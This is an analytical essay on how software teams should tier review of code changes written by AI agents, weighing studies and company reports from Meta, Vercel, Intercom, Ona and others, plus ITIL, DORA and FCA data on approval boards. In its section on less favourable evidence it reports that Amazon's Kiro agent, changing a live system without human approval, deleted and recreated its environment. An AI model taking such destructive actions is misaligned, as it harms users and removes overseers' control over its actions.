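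These figures are weak evidence about risk. A maintainer may reject a harmless change because someone else has already submitted the same fix, or may abandon it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* lists both among the main reasons for rejection, along with failing builds and tests. A low acceptance rate also doesn't measure how often the accepted changes cause harm, which a team needs to know when it sets a tier. And the data ends on August 1, 2025, so it comes from much older models than teams use now.

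The agents also did different work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that bug fixes made up 40% of Copilot's pull requests but 20% of those by OpenAI's Codex. Codex supplied 65% of the subset, so an average for "agents" is mostly an average for Codex on the tasks people gave it. The 46% rejection rate for fixes excludes Codex because the researchers couldn't systematically identify its contributions.

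*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) makes comparisons fairer by sorting the pull requests by task. Only 7,156 of the 33,596 pull requests were suitable, meaning that they were closed, had a permissive licence and had drawn at least one review or comment from someone other than their creator.

### More redundant code, and milder reviews

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared code written by agents and people in 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. Agents added about 24 lines to each file, and people added about 23. Very complex additions were rare, with five by agents and six by people.

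The clear difference was in redundancy, which Huang and colleagues measured in 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI. They used a model to convert each function into a list of numbers that represents what the code does, then compared every new function with every existing one:

redundancy of a pull request = highest similarity between any new function and any existing function

The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Part of the gap could come from the measure, because a pull request that adds ten functions has more chances of a close match than one that adds a single function. One project may also not be typical.

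If the finding holds more widely, it matters for the shop. Suppose an agent writes its own price-rounding function instead of using `money.js`. When someone later fixes a bug in `money.js`, the copy still has it. The dependency graph won't reveal the problem because the copy doesn't import the original.

Huang and colleagues also ran reviewers' comments through a program that classifies emotions. Comments on agents' pull requests showed less anger and disgust than comments on people's. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, but reviewers may see little point in being angry with a machine. The program was also trained on general English, not technical discussion. GitHub's guide cites this study as showing that reviewers "feel better about approving" agents' code, but a measure of tone can't support that claim.

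Redundant code usually causes trouble slowly, so it is a good reason to have reviewers ask whether new code duplicates existing code, but not a strong reason to put a change in a higher tier. GitHub recommends a quick search of the repository for every new helper function in an agent's pull request, and a tool could run that search on all changes, including those written by people.

### Intercom's revert rates

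*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, has the most striking figures in favour of agents. It reports that developers reverted 0.53% of AI-authored backend changes and 5.39% of human-authored ones. For the frontend, the part that users see, the rates were 0.22% for AI-authored changes and 2.00% for human-authored ones.

Intercom presents this as evidence that its automated pipeline is at least as good as human review. But its post doesn't mention adjusting for the kind of work in each group, which probably differed a lot. Over 93% of pull requests in Intercom's two main codebases are agent-driven. If the human-authored changes are roughly the remaining 7%, many of them may be work that engineers thought too difficult or urgent for an agent.

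An invented example shows how much this could matter. In each row, agents do worse than people:

| Kind of change | Share of agents' work | Agents' revert rate | Share of people's work | People's revert rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 97% | 0.3% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Difficult | 3% | 8% | 90% | 6% |
| **All changes** | **100%** | **0.53%** | **100%** | **5.42%** |

The totals almost match Intercom's backend figures, and they make agents look ten times safer. This result requires an extreme split between routine and difficult work, so task mix may not explain the whole gap. Other differences could add to it. Intercom's AI reviewer refuses to approve large pull requests, which pushes authors towards smaller ones. People may also write more of the emergency changes that a team always planned to revert. And if an agent can fix its own faulty change in minutes, a team may have it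 do that instead of reverting the change.

Comparing agent and human changes of the same type and size in the same project would help, as Milanese and colleagues did for test edits. Even then, the results could be skewed because people may give agents the easier bugs. A team could settle the question for itself by assigning tasks to agents and people at random, but this would be slow because faults are rare. Telling a 1% fault rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 changes in each group (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). A team that makes 1,000 changes a month would need almost five months of its entire output.

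### What authorship could add to a tier

"Agent" is too broad a category to be useful. A prepared job that updates one library every week has little in common with an agent that designs a new checkout. A team can learn more from the track record of each automated source, and Meta already sets separate rules for different sources. But a short clean record is weak evidence. After n changes with no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 clean changes that is 1%, the same rate the earlier example assumed for a change to authentication code. A team also can't infer much from the record about other kinds of work, and should start it again when the underlying model changes.

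The volume of agent-written changes is a problem, but reading each change more deeply is an odd response to it. If agents triple the number of changes and the fault rate stays the same, the team will have three times as many faults but no more reviewing time to find them. Limiting how many changes one source can have open at once would help more. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, practitioners proposed controls on the review queue, among other safeguards.

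An agent can also repeat one mistake in dozens of changes. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026), thinks AI code should only have to meet "the human error rate", but he warns that errors could spread widely if the big cloud companies all rely on the same coding platform. On a smaller scale, a reviewer who finds a fault in an agent's change should check that agent's other recent changes for it.

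The best argument for taking authorship into account is that nobody may understand an agent's change. If the person who requested the change doesn't read it, the reviewer is the only person who has thought about the code, whereas a human author would have thought about it too. Suppose authors catch half of their own faults before submitting, and reviewers catch 68% of what remains. Then 16% of faults get past both checks, but 32% get past the reviewer alone. Rewind's merge rule doesn't solve this, because it doesn't make anyone read the change. It would be better to ask the person who started the agent to read the change and explain it before anyone else reviews it.

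A rule based on authorship also needs a reliable way to identify authors. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies agents by their bot accounts, labels and commit metadata. This method misses code that an engineer copies from a chat window, so some of the "human" changes in these comparisons probably contain AI-written code. If labelled changes are reviewed more slowly, engineers also have a reason to remove the label. At a company like Intercom, a rule that raised the tier of every agent-written change would apply to 93% of all changes, which is almost the same as having no tiers.

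The shop could therefore leave authorship out of its tiers in general and add three narrower rules:

```
change made by an agent                    record the tool and model; same tier
tier 3 or 4, requester can't explain it    add one human reviewer
new automated source, or new model in it   tier 3 or higher until it has a record
```

The label has no downside for the author under the first line, so engineers have less reason to leave it off, and the shop can use it to compare fault rates later. The second line would also apply to a person who pastes in code without understanding it.

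## Which changes may merge without a human reviewer, and what happened where they did?

The biggest reduction in review is from one human reviewer to none. Several companies have made it for between a fifth and three-fifths of their changes, and they report few or no failures. These results are encouraging but weaker than they look, because the companies let only their safest changes skip review and most have counted too few changes to detect a doubling of harm.

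### Who approves, who merges and who reads

"Merged without human review" can describe several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who approves | Who merges | Does another person read the change? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-approve | Software | Usually the author | Not necessarily | Ona, Rewind |
| Auto-merge | Software | Software | No | Meta's automated changes |
| Deferred review | Software, for the time being | The author | Yes, after the merge | Some changes by Meta's engineers |

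Approval and merging can be automated as separate steps. The University of Cambridge's *Auto-merging renovatebot Merge Requests* describes a bot that proposes updates to software libraries and marks some of them to merge once CI passes. The university also requires approval from someone other than the author, so a second bot works with the first to automate that approval, and every update meets the rule without a person having to look at it.

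Announcements often don't distinguish between approving a change and merging it. Vercel claims that an agent "reviews and merges" 58% of the pull requests in its largest repository, but the agent can only approve a change or post a warning. At Ona, a person always merges. Stark says engineers now merge as soon as the approval arrives, while they still have the change in mind. The person who merges is therefore usually the author, and a second person may never read the code.

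Deferred review can only reduce the harm that happens after someone reads the change. Suppose a fault costs the online shop $1,000 a day and would otherwise go unnoticed for ten days. A reviewer who finds it after one day saves $9,000. If the fault instead charges every customer twice on the first night, the same reviewer saves almost nothing.

### How a change gets through RADAR

Meta's RADAR is the largest of these systems and the best documented. Adams and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages:

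1. RADAR identifies who or what wrote the change, which determines the later checks.
2. It checks whether that source is eligible.
3. Fixed checks exclude open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) and anything that needs additional reviews.
4. The change's Diff Risk Score must be low enough for its source.
5. An AI reviewer must place every part of the change in a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
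6. An automated change lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can ship immediately.

The checks differ by source. The sources include people, runbooks and codemods, which are scripts that make the same kind of edit in many places.

| Source | Condition for eligibility | Score threshold | AI reviews each change? | Human review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
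| Codemod with fixed rules | People have approved the script | None | No | None |
| Codemod that uses a language model | People have approved its configuration | P20 | Yes | None |
| Runbook | Clean record over 60 days | P20, or P50 for trusted runbooks | Yes | None |
| Person | Suitable role and a place in an on-call rotation | P5 by default | Yes | Deferred, or none after stricter checks |

The practice in the first row is a good one, and a small team could copy it. If a script renames a function in 5,000 separate changes, reading the script for an hour costs $120 at the earlier rate, while reviewing each change for five minutes would cost $50,000. But a mistake in the script would affect all 5,000 changes, so the script belongs in the shop's top tier.

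To qualify, a runbook needs 60 days without a production incident, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of landed changes. Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum, which matters because even a runbook with 600 clean changes could have a true incident rate of 0.5% (3/600), about three times the average in Meta's 2023 test of its risk score. The record may also make the runbook look safer than it is, because people reviewed its changes before it qualified.

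Daily caps, which range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook, limit the damage if the record turns out to be misleading. If a runbook starts producing a subtle fault and Meta takes three days to notice, a cap of 10 allows at most 30 faulty changes, while a cap of 2,000 allows up to 6,000.

A person's change faces a stricter threshold than a trusted runbook's. That is reasonable because a runbook repeats one kind of job, so its record is some guide to its next change, while a person may write almost anything. The thresholds aren't universal, as one organisation within Meta effectively switches the score off for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

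### Why Meta's ratios don't settle the question

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them (62%). Adams and colleagues report that its revert rate is one-third that of other changes and its production incident rate is one-fiftieth. They conclude that automation can relieve the review backlog without compromising safety.

The ratios would look much the same if skipping review did harm. These invented figures show how:

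| Changes | Human review? | Incidents per 100,000 changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those RADAR wouldn't select | Yes | 200 |
| Those RADAR would select | Yes | 2 |
| Those RADAR would select | No | 4 |

Here, skipping review doubles the number of incidents, yet the unreviewed changes still have one-fiftieth the incident rate of the others. Meta compared the top and bottom rows. To measure the effect of skipping review, it would have to compare the bottom two by sending some eligible changes to human reviewers at random. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes at random and that the result isn't a causal estimate.

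Selecting low-risk changes can by itself produce large differences in outcomes. In Meta's 2023 test, which split changes by risk score alone, the riskier half caused 270 incidents, nearly eight times the 35 caused by the safer half. RADAR adds fixed checks, an AI reviewer and a preference for simple jobs such as removing unused code, so a factor of 50 isn't surprising. At Vercel, low-risk changes that *did* get human review also had a lower revert rate than the repository's baseline (0.39% versus 1.7%), although the lower figure rests on only two reverts.

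Meta's rates may also understate the risk of the changes that RADAR landed, because they cover every change it reviewed, including those it didn't land. If all the incidents and reverts came from the 62% that it landed, those changes would have about 1/31 the incident rate of other changes and a little over half the revert rate.

A footnote in the paper is better evidence than the ratios. Experts examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though the wording is unclear. If they were right, the catch rate (c) for these faults was close to zero, and skipping review did no harm. Their judgement is more convincing because hindsight usually makes faults look easier to spot. But the experts presumably work for Meta, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents.

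Meta also loosened RADAR's score threshold from P25 to P50, and RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues write that this didn't make the system less safe, but they don't give the earlier approval rate or separate incident rates for the two periods, so nobody outside Meta can check that claim.

RADAR may well be worthwhile even if skipping review does some harm. In the invented example, the doubling adds about seven incidents across 331,720 landed changes. Reviewing each change for ten minutes would cost about $6.6 million, so review would save money only if the average incident cost more than about $1 million.

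### What a "330% reduction" could mean

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduces the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero.

DX, a company that measures developer productivity, reads the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. The figure could also mean that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%. If human-reviewed changes took ten hours, RADAR's would take about three hours on the first reading and about 2.3 on the second. The paper doesn't give the times in hours.

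The time that changes spend waiting for and undergoing review reportedly fell less, by 35%. Selection affects both figures, since simple changes would probably close sooner than difficult ones under any system.

### Vercel's trial

Vercel came closer to a proper comparison because it looked only at changes its classifier had labelled low risk. Before the trial, people had approved over half of the repository's pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Vercel then made human review optional for low-risk changes. It reverted none of the 671 changes that authors merged without review, and two (0.39%) of the 513 that were reviewed anyway.

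Vercel concludes that skipping review "made no measurable difference". That is literally true, but the trial could have measured only a very large difference. Given that there were two reverts in total, we can calculate how often both would fall in the reviewed group by chance:

| True effect of skipping review on the revert rate | Chance that both reverts fall in the reviewed group |
| --- | --- |
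| None | 19% |
| Doubles it | 8% |
| Quadruples it | 2.6% |

If skipping review doubled the revert rate, for example, each revert would have a 28% chance of being in the reviewed group (513 ÷ (513 + 2 × 671)), and both would be in that group about 8% of the time. The observed result is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely if skipping review has no effect as it is if skipping review doubles the rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result doesn't quite rule out a fourfold increase.

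Vercel calculates from the trial that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes was at most 0.6%, again at 95% confidence. A team that can tolerate six reverts in a thousand low-risk changes may not care whether review would have reduced that to two.

A bigger problem is that authors chose whether to have their changes reviewed. An author with doubts about a change has more reason to request review, so the reviewed changes may have been riskier to begin with. This would make skipping review look safer than it is.

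Counting reverts also misses some of what reviewers do. Reviewers requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. They would have sent back about six of the 671 unreviewed changes if that percentage covers only pull requests that got a review, or about 14 if it covers all low-risk pull requests. Some of those objections would have been about design or style.

The gains in speed are clearer. Average merge time in the repository fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9.0 hours instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. This is perhaps the best argument for letting safe changes merge without a reviewer, because it suggests that reviewers gave risky changes some of the time they saved. But the mix of changes may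 have shifted, and the "high risk" label may have prompted reviewers to mention security. The share of high-risk changes that people approved almost automatically barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

### How many changes a real test would need

To find out whether skipping review doubles the revert rate, a team could assign low-risk changes at random to review or no review. The number needed in each group is roughly

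n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate with review and p₂ is the rate without it. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a doubling of Vercel's 0.39%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0039 × 0.9961 + 0.0078 × 0.9922) ÷ 0.0039² ≈ 6,000

| What the team counts | Rate with review | Doubled rate | Changes needed in each group |
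| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverts, at Vercel's rate | 0.39% | 0.78% | 6,000 |
| Incidents, at the rate for the safer half in Meta's 2023 test | 0.039% | 0.077% | 61,000 |
| Incidents, at the rate in the invented example | 0.002% | 0.004% | 1.2 million |

Vercel's repository gets a little over 400 pull requests a week, so collecting 12,000 would take about 30 weeks even if every one were low risk. Vercel's trial was about the right size to detect a fivefold increase, which requires roughly 740 changes in each group.

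Meta could collect the 122,000 changes for the second row in about a week, since RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes in a day. But if RADAR's other checks make incidents as rare as in the third row, even Meta would need months to collect enough changes.

A small team could count something more common than reverts, such as any bug fix to the same code within two weeks. If 5% of changes normally need such a fix, the team could detect a rise to 10% with only about 430 changes in each group. Many of these fixes are trivial, though, so the team would learn less about serious harm.

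### Smaller rollouts with little or no recorded harm

Ona's figures mainly measure speed. Stark compares the four weeks before AI approval with the four weeks after. The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and median lead time fell from 4.1 hours to 1.1, which he reports as a 74% drop. Merged pull requests rose from 1,316 to 4,149, while contributors rose only from 39 to 43.

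The shorter wait for approval is almost certainly due to the AI. The other improvements are harder to attribute, because Ona also made authors choose their own reviewers instead of assigning them automatically, and engineers started writing smaller pull requests. If someone splits one piece of work into three, each part will merge sooner and the number of merged pull requests will triple, but the team won't have built anything more. Stark doesn't report a revert or incident rate. If the fault rate per change stayed the same, three times as many changes would have brought three times as many faults.

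At Rewind, the AI approves around 40% of pull requests, and North reports no reverts or incidents among them. His figures cover one week in shadow mode and one live week. At about 40 merges a day, the live week would have included roughly 80 AI approvals at most. Many of the approved changes were one-line updates to internal libraries that Rewind had already tested elsewhere. North calls the numbers directional and expects the AI-approved share to fall as the system covers more ordinary code.

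Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes a similar system at the messaging company Customer.io. The AI approves over 60% of pull requests, and the median merge time for those fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Bates reports no production incidents from more than 500 approvals.

Intercom auto-approves over 19% of its pull requests. It reverted none of the 100 or so in its pilot. It then shipped another 497 that AI had both written and approved, but it doesn't give a separate revert rate for those. It also points out that people had approved every product change that caused a past outage. If people approved all changes at the time, this doesn't show that AI approval is safer.

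Using the earlier 3/n rule, the table below shows how high the true failure rate could still be after each clean record:

| Company | Changes approved by AI | Failures reported | Highest plausible failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vercel | 671 | No reverts | 0.45% |
| Customer.io | About 500 | No incidents | 0.6% |
| Intercom (pilot) | About 100 | No reverts | 3% |
| Rewind (live week) | About 80 | No reverts or incidents | About 4% |

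Vercel's own limit of 0.6% is higher because Vercel used a stricter method. None of these records is long enough to be impressive. At the average incident rate in Meta's 2023 test (0.17%), 500 changes picked at random would have a 43% chance of causing no incident.

Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Of the four companies with the most detailed accounts, all but Meta sell tools or services to software teams. Vercel's product now has a setting that automatically approves low-risk pull requests. A company whose trial went badly would also have little reason to write about it.

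### What each policy lets through

A clean record is evidence only about the kinds of change that a policy allows, and the policies differ. In this table, "yes" means that a change can merge without a human reviewer if it passes the policy's other checks:

| Kind of change | Meta | Vercel | Ona | Rewind | Customer.io |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
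| Refactoring | Yes, if behaviour stays the same | Yes | Yes, under 1,000 lines | Yes, if low risk | With strong evidence |
| Library updates | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| Configuration | Some files blocked | Infrastructure: no | Infrastructure and CI: no | Infrastructure: no | Yes, if routine |
| Business logic | Sometimes | Payments: no | Yes | Yes, if low risk | Depends on complexity and risk |
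| Authentication | Depends on file blocks and AI review | No | No | No | Treated as higher risk |

All five policies let documentation changes merge without a human reviewer, and Vercel, Ona and Rewind all keep a person involved in changes to authentication. The most worrying rule is Customer.io's, which treats configuration files as routine. The company requires human review for infrastructure changes, but the outages described earlier suggest that a configuration change should be classified by how fast it reaches users.

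Vercel's low-risk category is mostly page styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features that are switched off. The category's revert rate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the shop let edits to `money.js` merge without human review. Ona's policy allows such merges, but Ona hasn't published a failure rate.

### Less favourable evidence

The 13-hour Amazon interruption described earlier is the clearest public example of a change that went wrong after engineers skipped approval. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that engineers let Kiro change a live system without human intervention, and that it deleted and recreated the system's environment. Landymore reports in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* that in both this outage and an earlier one, engineers made changes without a second person's approval, contrary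 to Amazon's usual practice. Amazon, however, blames access controls and says Kiro normally asks for authorisation.

Whichever account is right, deleting a live environment isn't a low-risk change. Vercel, Ona and Rewind would all have required a person to review a change to infrastructure, so the incident is a stronger reason to enforce such policies than to abandon them.

Unreviewed code is also easy to blame for outages it didn't cause. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, counts seven organisations that had major outages within five days in November 2026. One of them, Microsoft, denied that AI agents were involved and traced its outage to a bug in a fix it had shipped in July. The bug did no harm until the servers came under a certain kind of load. Woodruff believes that people had reviewed and tested all the failed systems in the traditional way, though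 he offers little evidence for the other six.

AI may have contributed indirectly. In *A failure of implementation*, Forlini (2026) attributes some of that month's outages to patches for security flaws that AI had found. If AI finds flaws faster, teams have more urgent changes to review and less time for each one.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had an outage because of AI code. That figure doesn't separate reviewed changes from unreviewed ones. If an organisation merges thousands of AI-written changes, one will probably cause an outage eventually, even if people read them all.

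*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI merged, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Much of the AI feedback on the unsuccessful ones was noise. But the lack of a human reviewer may not explain the lower merge rate, because maintainers may ignore pull requests they don't want, leaving an AI as the only reviewer.

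*Pomona* (2026) describes a system at Bloomberg that proposes small improvements to code quality, all of which a person must review. Over three months, one team accepted 32 of its 39 pull requests, 28 of them without edits. Reviewers rejected or altered the other 11 (28%), even though the changes were simple. Two of the rejections were about formatting, so merging everything might not have caused an outage, but it would have left the team with code it didn't want. A revert count would probably have missed most of that code.

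He and colleagues provide the best independent evidence that lighter review did no obvious harm. After an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. But the company introduced automatic approval only late in the study, so this result mostly reflects lighter human review rather than no human review.

### What a team loses besides fault-finding

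Finding faults is only one purpose of review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* also lists enforcing standards, mentoring junior developers and spreading knowledge of how a system fits together. GitHub, which sells an AI reviewer, describes pull request discussions as "team classrooms" where a new engineer can learn the history behind strange code.

Adams and colleagues claim, based on an unpublished analysis of reviewer networks, that RADAR's gains in efficiency currently outweigh the loss of shared knowledge. They warn that the balance may shift as RADAR covers more changes. At Vercel, some teams chose to keep reviewing low-risk changes, partly to share knowledge. About 70% of the voluntary reviews had no comments, so any learning mostly came from reading rather than discussion.

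The loss may be greatest where code grows fastest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, but under 30% of pull requests from "fleet operators", contributors who submit unusually large numbers of changes. If an agent wrote the code and nobody reviewed it, the first person to read it may be an engineer who has to repair it in an emergency.

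The earlier decision rule can include this benefit:

p × L × c + K > R

K is the value of what the reviewer learns. For the ten-line documentation fix, K would have to exceed about $9 to justify a review, which seems unlikely. For a small change to the shop's refund code, K could easily exceed the value of finding the faults a reviewer would catch.

Engineers can also keep that knowledge by meeting weekly to go through a summary of the changes. Suppose 100 changes a week merge unread at the shop. Reviewing each for five minutes would cost $1,000, and only one person would learn from each change. A half-hour meeting of five engineers would cost $300, and all five would learn something about each part of the system.

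He and colleagues recommend keeping track of which code people no longer review. The shop could do this by component and add one line to its policy:

```
application code with no human-read change in 90 days   next change needs one reviewer
```

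## Does heavier approval make high-risk changes safer?

Letting safe changes merge without a reviewer frees time for risky ones, but this helps only if the extra attention prevents failures. Companies have required extra approval for risky changes for decades, yet there is little evidence that it makes them safer. A committee that doesn't know the code probably catches few faults. At Meta, assigning an extra reviewer with relevant experience led authors to rework or abandon more of their riskiest changes, but Meta hasn't reported whether fewer incidents followed.

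### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Many large organisations base their approval rules on ITIL (the Information Technology Infrastructure Library), a set of guides to running computer services that the British government began in the 1980s. ITIL sorts changes into three classes:

| Class | Example at the online shop | Who approves it | Closest part of the shop's policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
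| Standard | Renewing the certificate that lets browsers connect securely | Nobody each time, because someone approved the procedure in advance | Tier 1 |
| Normal | Moving card payments to a new provider | A manager or a board, depending on the risk | Tiers 3 and 4 |
| Emergency | Repairing a checkout that has stopped working | A small group that can decide quickly | The exception for kill switches |

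The riskiest normal changes, which many firms call major changes, usually go to a change advisory board (CAB). *Implementing technology change*, a 2021 review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines a CAB as a body that supports the assessment, prioritisation, authorisation and scheduling of changes. Its members might come from operations, security, customer support and the business side. Although the board is called advisory, many organisations require its approval before a major change can go ahead.

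O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* explains that ITIL's process suited large, infrequent changes, while smaller ones "flowed under the bar". ITIL's standard change is the older form of today's unreviewed tier. Before the shop's staff renew a certificate for the first time, someone reads the procedure and considers what could go wrong. After that, anyone on the team can follow it without asking. Meta treats its codemods similarly: people approve the script once and don't read the changes it then makes.

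Vercel's low-risk tier goes further by approving whole categories of work, such as styling and refactoring, in which each change may contain code that no reviewer has seen. Long experience with standard changes is therefore a good argument for approving repeated procedures in advance, but weak evidence for merging new code unread.

ITIL itself has moved away from central boards. Under ITIL 4, released in 2019, organisations choose a "change authority" for each kind of change, which can be a board, a manager or a colleague on the same team. The guidance describes decentralised approval and peer review as common in fast-moving organisations. A company can therefore follow ITIL without sending every risky change to a board.

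### What DORA's surveys found

The best-known evidence against approval boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group, now part of Google Cloud, that surveys software professionals about how they work. Its founders published the book *Accelerate* in 2018. The book's finding on approvals is based on surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

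Approval by someone outside the team, such as a manager or a board, was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, and had "no correlation with change fail rate", according to the book quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. The book concludes that such approval is worse than having no approval process at all.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* looked at the question again with almost 1,000 respondents. People whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be "low performers". It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. People who clearly understood their approval process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times as likely to be in the "elite" group.

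DORA also found support for one explanation of how approval boards could make failures more common. Approval takes time, so teams release changes in larger batches, which fail more often. At the online shop, which merges about 1,000 changes a month, a board that met every two weeks would approve about 460 changes at a time. If the release then failed, engineers would have to search about 460 changes for the cause, compared with about 33 under daily releases.

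However, the 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approval boards than it seems. DORA defined performance by how often a team releases, how long a change takes to go live, how quickly the team recovers from a failure, and what share of changes fail. Three of those four measure speed. A board slows delivery almost by design, so it can push an organisation into the low-performing group even if it prevents failures.

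Only 12% of the sample were low performers. If half of the respondents had formal approval, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 17% of those with formal approval were low performers, compared with 7% of those without it.

### Why surveys can't settle the cause

Octopus Deploy notes that some organisations set up an approval board after a series of failed releases, while others do so to comply with financial rules or to keep authors from approving their own work. Amazon similarly responded to its March 2026 outages by requiring two reviewers for critical systems. If organisations that already have more failures are more likely to have boards, comparing them with organisations without boards can make a useful board look ineffective.

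Suppose an approval board cuts an organisation's failure rate by a quarter, from 8% to 6% if its systems are fragile and from 4% to 3% if they aren't. If two-thirds of organisations with boards have fragile systems, but only a quarter of those without boards do, the average failure rate is 5% in both groups. A survey would find no correlation between having a board and the failure rate, even though every board was preventing failures.

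The survey's response scale is another, probably bigger, problem. Respondents in 2019 estimated their failure rate by choosing a band, and the lowest band ran from 0% to 15%. A board that cut failures from 4% to 2% would not have changed the answer. Among the financial firms the FCA studied, only 1.6% of changes caused an incident, so most of those firms would presumably have chosen the lowest band with or without a board.

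Each response is also one person's impression of an organisation, and someone who resents waiting for a board's approval may rate everything else more negatively. DORA recruited respondents by asking people to pass the survey on, and acknowledges that the sample is probably limited to organisations already familiar with its preferred methods.

DORA's conclusion may still be right. People far from the code could plausibly miss faults in it, and waiting could lead to larger releases. But DORA makes a causal claim when it writes that boards "negatively impact" stability, while the statistical model behind that claim uses correlations. In its 2019 report, DORA also describes heavy approval as "negatively correlated" with failure rates in 2014, which literally means that heavier approval went with fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because DORA cites the same 2014 research in the next paragraph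 as finding no such benefit.

### What boards approved at 23 financial firms

The FCA had better data on failures. It collected figures from 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms on over a million changes they made in 2019 and the incidents those changes caused. The firms had recorded these events as they happened, so the results depend less on memory and opinion.

| Kind of change | Number | Share that caused an incident |
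| --- | --- | --- |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |

Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some did not reject any all year. The FCA suggests that many boards may work more like "flight control", which organises traffic, than like a check on quality.

The firms averaged about 57 major changes a week each. If a single board handled them all in a two-hour weekly meeting, it had about two minutes for each. Large firms may have had several boards, but even four would have had only about eight minutes per change.

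The approval rate alone doesn't show that the boards were useless. Suppose they rejected exactly 10% of major changes, or about 7,600. If they chose those at random, they prevented about 290 incidents, a tenth of those that would otherwise have occurred. If every rejected change would have caused an incident, they prevented about three-quarters of them. So a 90% approval rate is compatible with a catch rate (c) anywhere from 10% to 74%. Boards can also improve a change without rejecting it, because people who expect awkward questions may prepare better. This is the only way a board that approves everything for a year can prevent incidents.

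Boards also did not necessarily cause the high failure rate of major changes. Firms sent those changes to boards because the changes were dangerous. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the failure rate on the changes' complexity and the difficulty of splitting them into smaller parts. The rate without a board is unknown and might have been 3.8% or 6%.

Firms speed up or skip some of the usual checks for emergency changes, yet these changes caused incidents slightly less often than others. The FCA suggests that staff may be especially careful in an emergency, or that firms may not record a new incident when one is already open for the same problem. Such missing records would make emergency changes look safer than they are.

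Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year had fewer incidents per change. Experience may make a process work better. But firms with few incidents also have less reason to reorganise their approvals, so the low incident rate could be why they kept the same arrangements.

### The case for keeping a board

Defenders of formal change management argue that its critics have tested only part of it. Forrester, a firm that sells research and advice to companies, lists three purposes for change management in *The New Change Management*: coordinating work, reducing risk and keeping an audit trail. It argues that the research behind *Accelerate* compared central approval with local approval, but did not compare having a process with having none.

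Forrester reports that organisations with effective change management had much better availability. That isn't very informative if the respondents judged effectiveness themselves, because people whose systems rarely fail will naturally think well of their process. Forrester also found that organisations that sent every change to a board had no better availability, business results or failure rates than others. This finding is more persuasive because it goes against the practice Forrester is defending.

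Teams do need to coordinate their changes. Suppose the shop's payments team plans to switch providers on the same night that another team upgrades the database. Each change could be safe alone, but if checkout fails, nobody will know which one to undo. No reviewer of either change would see the clash, but a shared calendar would show it without requiring anyone's approval.

Accountability matters most when a change involves a business decision. An engineer can judge whether new refund code works, but a manager should decide whether to release it with a known defect before a busy weekend. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that boards help teams coordinate, improve the process and weigh decisions such as speed against business risk, while colleagues review the code. Supporters and critics of heavier approval therefore mostly agree, except about whether a board should approve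 individual changes.

The best argument for central approval is that it may prevent rare, severe failures. A board that prevents one disaster in ten years could be worth having, but that benefit would not show up in a survey or an average failure rate. In the FCA's data, changes caused 7.4% of incidents that customers noticed but 24% of those that firms rated as high severity, so failed changes seem to do more damage than most other problems.

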